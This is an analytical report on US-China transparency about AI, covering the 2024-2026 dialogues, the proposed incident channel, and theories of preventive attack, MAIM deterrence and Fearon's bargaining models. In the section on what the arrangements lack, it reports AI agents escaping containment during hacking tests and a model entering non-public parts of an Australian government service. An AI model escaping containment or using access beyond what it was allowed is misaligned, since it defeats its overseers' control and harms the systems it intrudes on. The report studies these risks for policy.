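# Transparency between AI rivals: formal monitoring, informal contacts and the risk of a strike

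## What does transparency between rivals mean, and how much do the United States and China have on AI?

Transparency between rival states is the information that one state can obtain about another's capabilities, programmes or plans through disclosure, inspection or contact. During the Cold War it mainly concerned nuclear weapons and large armies. Since 2024 the United States and China have also occasionally discussed transparency about artificial intelligence (AI). AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds faults in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, and outsiders cannot easily tell which use its owner intends.

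A government that knows little about a rival's AI work may suspect a secret breakthrough and decide to sabotage or bomb the programme while it still can. More openness might calm that suspicion or confirm it. As of December 2026, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit what either may build, and neither has any right to inspect the other's work.

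### Terms

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by wrecking a data centre because it might produce a decisive model in three years. It launches a pre-emptive attack to forestall an enemy attack that it believes is imminent, for example by disabling a command network because missiles seem about to leave their silos. "Strike" covers both, and it includes sabotage and cyberattack as well as bombing. Many preventive attacks stem from a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against others.

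Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They do not limit what either side builds. Arms control restricts what states may build, deploy or use, and verified arms control adds a way to check that they comply.

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, with or without its consent. Verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping a specific commitment. For example, a state can monitor a rival's data centres by photographing them from orbit, but it can verify compliance only once there is an agreed limit on data centres to compare the photographs with. Experts use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, sensors and other remote collection that a state uses to watch a rival without entering its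 territory.

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Track 2 talks include only private experts, as in the AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. All the meetings and agreements between the two governments described below are Track 1.

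### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. Their separate accounts of the talks partly explain why. The Americans had come to discuss the safety of advanced systems, and said afterwards that they had also raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions and pressure on China's AI industry. Beijing found it hard to separate talk about the risks of AI from the US export controls on chips, which the two governments were still disputing two and a half years later.

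The two countries made more progress on a narrower subject in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this one sentence took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The statement does not cover software that may inform the decision, such as programs that analyse intelligence or recommend targets, and it gives neither side a way to check that the other is complying. CNAS urged the governments to have working-level experts settle what putting it into practice would mean. When Donald Trump, back in office, met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese side raised AI as a possible area of cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in detail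 and no further talks had followed by the following spring.

The United States and China both declined to sign a joint declaration on the responsible use of military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter cited in the article, thought that each country had its own reasons but that two obstacles held back both. In his view, military AI is so secret that checking compliance would be extremely difficult, and a state that kept the rules would fear that its adversary was breaking them. He also thought that the technology changes far faster than governments can write rules for it, so both countries saw the declaration's general principles as incomplete and of limited value to sign.

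Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by a US president since 2017, changed the setting for US-Chinese talks on AI more than their content. The leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Pete Hegseth became the first US defence secretary to accompany a president to China, and the Chinese account of the talks included a call for better use of communication channels, including military ones. Yet Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart do not seem to have met separately, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

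### The September agreement

Substantive talks on AI began in September 2026 through the two countries' trade negotiators. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. US officials there proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and described them as part of the trade consultations. Bessent also spoke of an emergency hotline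 and of reaching a common view on major dangers such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

Trump had made plain that he was not looking for limits on AI. On 24 September, the day of the talks, he wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). According to Xinhua's official account, Xi told him that the two countries should each develop their strengths and not guard against one another, that they could continue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that they should together prevent misuse and keep the technology under human control (李 and 颜, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026).

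The outcome was two short commitments, which each government published in its own words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them together. The two countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and open a channel to communicate about incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum concerns military crises in general, and neither government's summary includes it in the AI channel.

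The texts differ most visibly in vocabulary, and the difference can mislead. In technical writing, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI, in official American usage, so the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Beijing's text uses "AI" throughout.

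| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status in September | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Topics announced for November | Testing before release, human judgment, alerts | Risks and benefits, with no further detail |
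| Humans in military decisions | Bessent reports an agreement | Absent from the official account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Limits on development | None | None |

The texts make closely matching commitments, so neither government can later deny having promised a channel, but they differ on its purpose. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist said to Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, that China had long favoured broad, multilateral rules on AI, including ethical standards, while Washington wanted something limited to safety and early warning. The journalist added that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. Guo replied that China was also willing to keep in touch with the United States through government dialogue on AI, which he linked both to the good of AI worldwide and to the wider relationship, according to Eastmoney's *中美人工智能对话机制更多体现美方思路？*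 (2026). Ten days later, a reporter asked his colleague Mao Ning when the first session would take place and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

A fuller Chinese agenda did appear, though not as official policy. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster, quoted someone close to the Chinese negotiators as explaining that time had been very short in September and that the governments had left specific questions for November. For November, the commentary proposed that the two sides define a "major risk", decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, and specify which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information. It also called for consequences when a government fails to report,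 which goes well beyond anything in the September texts. Each side could then accuse the other of breaking its commitment, which would raise the question of verification that both governments have avoided.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent set out American expectations for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he warned against illusions about their differences, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would provide some transparency, though modest,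 because each government would learn how the other tests models for danger but little about which models the other has.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over advanced chips. Trump told NBC afterwards that the two had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day he told an audience that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports both remarks.

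A day later, Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This is the claim that matters most for the risk of war, but it came from only one side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him stating the rule in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". These are different rules. If a commander ordered an offensive and a drone then picked its own targets, that would break a rule about any military decision but might satisfy one about launching major operations.

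According to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a Xinhua report from Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. The report also says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. It does not mention military decisions. It describes Trump as proposing cooperation on "super intelligence", a Chinese rendering of his own term, while Xi refers only to "artificial intelligence".

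Bessent's report is still plausible. At A Coruña the Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, had called for weapon systems to remain under human control (Geopolitechs), and the United States has published principles for military AI. But if both governments merely repeated positions they already held, each learned little new about the other's forces from the understanding. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

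It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November. On 24 November, after the leaders had gone home, the caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month. By 5 December no report of a separate session, or document from one, had been made public. Officials may have met without announcing it. Either government could also count the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen as the session, since they promised only an "exchange" in the September texts. In either case, no result has been published. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

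### What the arrangements lack

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but almost everything about how it would operate is undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists what public statements had not specified two days before the Shenzhen meeting: who would staff the channel, which incidents would be reportable, and what either side should do after an alert. The Shenzhen statements did not specify these details either.

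The threshold for an alert is hard to set because AI accidents have become fairly common. CNAS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI separately reported that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise in June, though it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Would a similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry call for an alert? A low threshold fills the channel with minor events, so recipients stop paying attention, but if the threshold is too high, the other government may discover an intrusion before it is told and draw its own conclusions.

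According to EconoTimes's summary, Christopher LaRoche's main argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was that one side could misread a technical event as an attack if the two lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. CNAS had offered examples of such events in the spring: an AI system that launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or an autonomous drone ship that collides with another country's vessel.

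The channel's staffing also matters. The talks have so far run through Bessent and the trade teams. Someone receiving an alert at night would need to know whether the event described is technically possible, and to quickly reach the military commanders who might otherwise respond to it. Finance officials are an unlikely choice to operate such a channel, though they can negotiate it.

The sender also decides what information goes through the channel. A government that reports an incident admits a failure and may reveal a capability, so it has reasons to delay the report or leave out facts. The receiving government can compare the report with its own intelligence, but it has no agreed way to verify it. None of the published commitments provides for inspections, declarations of facilities or data on the size of programmes.

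The United States and China have also not agreed on any limit on AI development that such information could help to verify. The only existing limits are those the United States imposes on China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including through rented data centres abroad. The restrictions target compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

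### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan, writing between the September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting, proposed assessing the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and ease communication, and that could lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. She warned against judging the dialogue and the channel as arms control, because they would not restrain innovation in either country or alter the balance of AI power between them, and they had no means of enforcement or verification.

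Her case does not depend on better relations between the two governments. Both believe they must win the competition in AI, and both expect military advantages from it, from faster intelligence analysis to autonomous weapons. Both also fear how it might affect decisions about nuclear weapons. The Chinese government warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and damage the global strategic balance. So the two can keep competing and still want fewer accidents. Lonergan adds that Beijing considers how AI affects the security of the Communist Party's rule as well as relations between states. The two governments may therefore mean different things by "AI risk".

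The description fits the published record, and the Shenzhen meeting gives no reason to revise it. Nobody has defined the "minimum guardrails", so they restrict nothing. An agreed rule on humans in military decisions would come closer to arms control, because it would restrict how armed forces use a technology. The two governments would have to publish the same rule, and even then an outside observer could hardly tell whether a human had approved a particular order.

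Sceptics doubt that even non-binding steps are worthwhile. CNAS, which favours talks, reports two of their objections: that any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China, and that Beijing has a poor record of keeping promises, such as the 2015 deal on cybersecurity. The first objection has little force against a channel that binds nobody. The second is more serious, because an alert helps only if the government receiving it believes it, and past broken promises make that less likely. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

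If the incident channel eventually works, it will be useful mostly in a crisis. A prompt and credible call could stop a government from mistaking a runaway program for the start of an attack and retaliating or striking first. The channel will be much less useful to a government that fears what its rival will be able to do in a few years.

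## Could fear of a rival's secret AI work lead to a strike?

Most researchers who have studied the question think the United States and China are unlikely to go to war over AI, though they are less confident that sabotage is unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether AGI might lead states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. They judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

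In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that competition over AI would lead to an attack only if it made leaders more interested in using force and deterrence then failed because they decided that force was worth the risk. Burdette and Demelash identify variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack. A leader would have to estimate how far, how fast and for how long AGI would shift power, whether an attack could stop that shift, and what the attacker stood to lose.

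### How large a shift in power?

Mueller lists four kinds of power that enthusiasts say AGI would give a state: weapons and cyberattacks that no other state can withstand, defences that can stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools that can reshape a rival's politics. A leader who expected a rival to gain all four would have a strong motive to attack first.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the same collection that the military fears are overblown, because AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite having a minuscule economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. To escape this threat, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike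 or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

Fearon thinks neither a disarming first strike nor a near-perfect missile shield is likely. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps could fail, and nobody can rehearse the operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not estimate the odds with any confidence. The defender can also add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. An enemy could overwhelm a missile shield with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon concludes that being first to AGI would give a state only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed rival, in which case neither an all-out race nor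 an attack would make much sense.

He does see a danger in smaller changes. If AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, a premeditated attack would still be improbable, but each side might fear the other more in a crisis. Countermeasures also take time. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 navies would face detection methods they had not expected until far beyond the period they now plan for, and some submarines now on order would not yet have been deployed. In this hypothetical case, submarines could become detectable faster than a government could replace them.

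In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question whether people can judge if a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, comparing them to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies to such arguments that if AI might do anything physics allows, there is no basis for setting policy, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Few people who stress that superintelligence is unknowable want to go that far.

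### How fast, and for how long?

A large shift in power creates less pressure to strike if it comes slowly, because the weaker state has time to catch up, find allies or negotiate. AGI looks different because one state might pull far ahead within months if each generation of AI systems improved the next. Rendall and colleagues think governments would be especially likely to risk war if this were clearly happening in a rival's laboratories.

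How long a lead would last matters just as much, and on this point the case for attacking is weaker. The arms control specialists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the Kreps and colleagues collection, expect the major powers to reach important milestones in AI at nearly the same time. They add that a state with a temporary lead would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last, which should discourage dramatic moves. Spies could shorten a lead further by stealing the models or the methods behind them.

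The Chinese government might therefore prefer to let the Americans develop AGI first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets American firms innovate first, obtains their results through espionage and tries to use them better. Attacking the American laboratories would then destroy work that China wanted to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI belonging to a private company.

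These uncertainties help to explain why a government may be more tempted to attack to defend its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A government that attacks to prevent a monopoly must rely on forecasts that the rival is close to AGI, that AGI will be as powerful as its enthusiasts expect, and that the rival will keep its advantage long enough to use it. A government that already has AGI has seen what the technology can do and knows what it stands to lose. It may also be better able to attack and to defend itself afterwards. But it is less desperate than a government that expects to lose everything.

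If Burdette and Demelash are right about this, the state that is ahead may be more dangerous than the state that is behind. The United States leads in the most advanced models, so it is more likely than China to have a monopoly and a competitor closing in. This differs from the usual scenario, in which a fearful China attacks American data centres.

### Would an attack work, and at what cost?

A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI programme could target its data centres, chip factories and power supply, the models themselves, or the people who build them. Mueller lists methods including missile strikes, cyberattacks, physical sabotage and assassination. States have used or considered nearly all of these to stop others from building nuclear weapons. Open attack and covert sabotage differ so much in their drawbacks and effects that a single estimate of "the risk of a strike" can mislead.

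An open attack could do more damage, but no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Crippling an industry of that size would also take far more than a few strikes with low casualties. Either country could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, such as training a model.

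During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles. Governments might take a similar risk again if they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage in AI. The comparison has limits, because the missiles were weapons that American aircraft had photographed, while a model's abilities can't be photographed and its owner can say that it is for designing drugs.

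Covert sabotage is much easier to contemplate. A cyberattack that corrupts a training run may cost very little, and Mueller points out that a state has little reason not to try a cheap attack, even if the chance of success is tiny. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Nobody would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for an attack below some level of severity, and neither side knows that level in advance.

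Retaliation in kind might also fail to deter a country that is losing the race. If China were behind and damaged an American laboratory, and the United States damaged a Chinese one in return, China might be satisfied with the exchange, because it would have given up a weaker programme to hurt a stronger one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen.

However, attacks small enough to conceal usually achieve less. Specialists disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme, and a brief delay may not be worth the danger of discovery. Sabotage is most likely to escalate if it is discovered, because the victim might retaliate openly or mistake the intrusion for the first move in a larger attack. A victim that had not discovered the sabotage could also overestimate its own strength in a later crisis, and Rendall and colleagues worry that both sides might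 then go to war expecting to win.

AI facilities could also come under attack in a war that began over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status is the most likely cause of a war between the two powers. In such a war, each side would have ordinary military reasons to attack the other's data centres. Reassurance that covered only AI would do little to prevent that.

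### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

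The argument starts from the fear that one state will build a superintelligence alone, which other great powers would see as a threat to their survival. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, so those powers would disable any project that tried to build a superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes them launching cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. A state that expected this response would not try, so nobody would have to attack.

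Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a reply the same month. They doubted that the threat would be credible, for reasons that later critics have repeated. First, no clear threshold separates an ordinary AI project from a bid for superintelligence. Under MAIM, a government has to recognise a stage of research inside someone else's laboratory, which is much easier to miss than a nuclear attack on its own territory.

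Poor intelligence makes this worse, because a government that cannot tell how far a rival has got may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A strike would also have to hit many targets, since a large programme can lose several data centres and resume work elsewhere. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

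Another objection is that MAIM calls for attacks on other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* denies this in its list of questions and answers. It describes a form of deterrence that may soon exist whether or not anyone wants it, just as analysts of mutual assured destruction described a nuclear stand-off without recommending nuclear war. States already have the means to sabotage AI projects and reasons to threaten to do so. The paper contrasts its view with aggressive calls to seize a strategic monopoly through superintelligence, and says that MAIM could prevent escalation "if carefully maintained".

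That is a fair answer to the charge of advocacy, but it does not address the RAND researchers' objections, which concern whether the threat would work. To maintain MAIM carefully, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project and develop a way to detect one, and they have done neither. MAIM therefore needs considerable transparency to be stable. Without it, a nervous government might sabotage a rival early as a precaution.

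In the game-theoretic model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would gain the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is expected to hold both sides back, but in this model both sides carry out the sabotage.

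In *The Manhattan Trap*, which Rendall and colleagues cite, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual case for racing is also a case against it. People who want the United States to race usually say that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, China has a strong reason to use force to stop the United States from building it, so racing invites an attack. If it is false, the race loses its main justification. A supporter of racing could reply that China might believe in the advantage but have no workable way to attack. That reply is strong for open war but weaker for sabotage. It also gives the leading state a reason to hide its progress, which would leave its rival unsure how far it had got.

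### Ambiguity or speed?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that the main danger is uncertainty about rivals' progress. She thinks the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when everyone knows that something powerful may be coming but nobody can tell how close a rival is. Outsiders can hardly see progress in AI, which lies in data, code and private computing clusters, whereas governments could count missiles. States that cannot tell a defensive project from an offensive one tend to assume the worst, and striking early can start to look sensible. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

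Kreps concludes that moving quickly to AGI could be safer than moving slowly, because the uncertain period would be shorter. AGI might also help governments foresee how a rival would react in a crisis. But she assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of computing facilities and similar signs. She admits that a state counting on a temporary lead may refuse to share information, and that a state that shares information when its rivals don't may put itself at a disadvantage.

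Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sees the speed of change as the problem. The Cold War became more stable only after years of diplomacy, strategic thinking and confidence-building measures. With AI, he argues, the balance could change within weeks or months, and a government might believe it had little time to act. If it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, it might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. Brundage calls this "preemptive war", although in this report's terms it would be a preventive attack.

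He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can step in. Such a war could start without anyone deciding to attack. Hotlines may be too slow unless governments prepare them for this kind of emergency.

Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's timetable. If it continues that way, the ambiguous period may be short, as Kreps would like, but governments will have little time to build the openness that her argument requires.

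Kreps and Brundage therefore disagree less than it seems. Kreps wants development to be fast and visible, and Brundage wants safety standards with a way to verify them. Neither supports development that is both fast and secret. The collection's editors identify the hard question as whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. The evidence so far suggests that it does, since Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about risks but not to disclose what they are building.

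### What do leaders believe?

A leader could order an attack based on mistaken beliefs about AGI. Mueller stresses that what decision-makers expect from the technology matters more for stability than what it can really do. Fearon may be correct that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, but leaders who don't accept his argument could still order a strike. The newsletter Import AI drew a similar conclusion from *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper. It wrote that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

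There is little public evidence about those beliefs. American politicians often describe AI as a race that only one side can win. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended that the government start a programme to acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite these statements as signs of a dangerous narrative, but note that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A leader who talks this way plainly thinks that losing would be serious, but may not be willing to attack to avoid it. The United States has so far relied on export controls and on staying ahead.

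Officials closer to defence policy mostly seem unsure. When Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, none expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would change international security or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said decision-makers were torn between hearing that AI will end the human race and hearing that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought decision-makers had enough information but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. The interviews come from an AI company and do not show what Chinese leaders think, but they do not suggest that a security establishment is preparing to attack over AGI.

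No public record shows that either government has planned to attack the other's AI programme out of fear of AGI. The lack of records is stronger evidence against plans for open war than against plans for sabotage. Preparations for a bombing campaign would be hard to hide for long and would need political support, whereas a small intelligence unit could plan a cyberattack in secret, and a successful attack might look like an ordinary software fault.

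Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI. Any protection this scepticism gave is weakening now that presidents discuss AI at summits. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an anxious rival. He doubts that the US government could follow this advice even if it tried, because AI companies have far more influence than it does over how people see AGI, and they attract investment by promising that AGI will change everything.

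## When does openness make a strike less likely, and when more?

Openness makes a strike less likely when a government fears a programme that does not exist, or one that it can still deter its rival from starting. Openness can make a strike more likely when it confirms the government's fear or shows an attacker where to aim. Political scientists developed most of the theory behind these effects with armies and nuclear weapons in mind, and it only partly applies to AI.

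### Hidden information and commitment problems

The usual starting point is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by James Fearon, who also doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence. Fearon asked why rational governments fight, since war destroys things that both sides could have kept. Suppose two states dispute a territory, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 50% of the territory to the first state and 30% to the second. Any division that gives the first state between 50% and 70% is better for both than fighting. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from agreeing on such a division.

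One obstacle is hidden information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and it has a reason to bluff, because a state that seems stronger gets a better deal. Talking doesn't reveal which states are strong, since a weak state would make the same claims as a strong one. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, perhaps because the Japanese army concealed its abilities. Fearon notes that the British, who were Japan's allies, had a more accurate view. Openness can remove this kind of ignorance if the evidence is hard to fake.

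The other obstacle is the commitment problem of a rising state, whose promises of later moderation nobody can enforce. It can cause a war even between governments that know everything about each other. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, p₂ is its higher chance later, and c is the harm war would do to the declining state. δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much governments value the next period compared with the present one. Roughly, the declining state gains by attacking if its coming loss of power is large compared with the harm from war. The more it cares about the future, the smaller the loss of power that will lead it to attack.

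Both governments in this model agree on all the numbers, and Fearon stresses that preventive war occurs partly because they agree. The declining state may attack even if it expects no invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept when its rival is stronger. If Chinese leaders were sure that the United States was about to build a decisive AI system and would use it to dictate terms, American openness would only help them predict more accurately when that would happen. Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength, as a European power sometimes did when it gained territory and let the others make compensating gains. For AI, that would mean sharing technology or accepting limits.

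Pre-emptive attack also comes from a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If striking first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division of the stake is safe. With combined costs of 20% of the stake, for example, peace would fail if a state had a 70% chance of winning when it struck first and a 45% chance when its rival did. Fearon thought such extreme cases rare, and found that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He expected that the advantage of striking first would mostly leave less room for compromise. Detailed knowledge of a rival's facilities can increase that advantage.

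### Can a state prove that it means no harm?

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the two states' goals conflict and both states know it. Real governments are often unsure whether their goals conflict, so openness about intentions could matter. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models a declining state that responds to its rival's rise with limited containment. This gives the rival less reason to feign goodwill, so its friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In the model, this evidence is enough to prevent war even when power shifts greatly, and preventive war occurs only if the rising state's goals are known to be incompatible with the declining state's.

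AI may be a harder case. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. A sacrifice made today to show restraint may look small beside what that power would bring, so an aggressive government could make it and wait. A peaceful government could also change its mind or lose office before gaining that power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise treats commitment problems as the more serious of Fearon's two causes of war in the case of superintelligence.

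Yet Patell and Guest think that realistic uncertainty makes reassurance easier. A rival may doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to destroy its adversaries. If the rival gives each claim even odds, assuming the previous ones are true, it sees a one in eight chance of disaster, and modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking. Openness would lower that estimate if it revealed American restraint, but raise it if it revealed rapid American progress.

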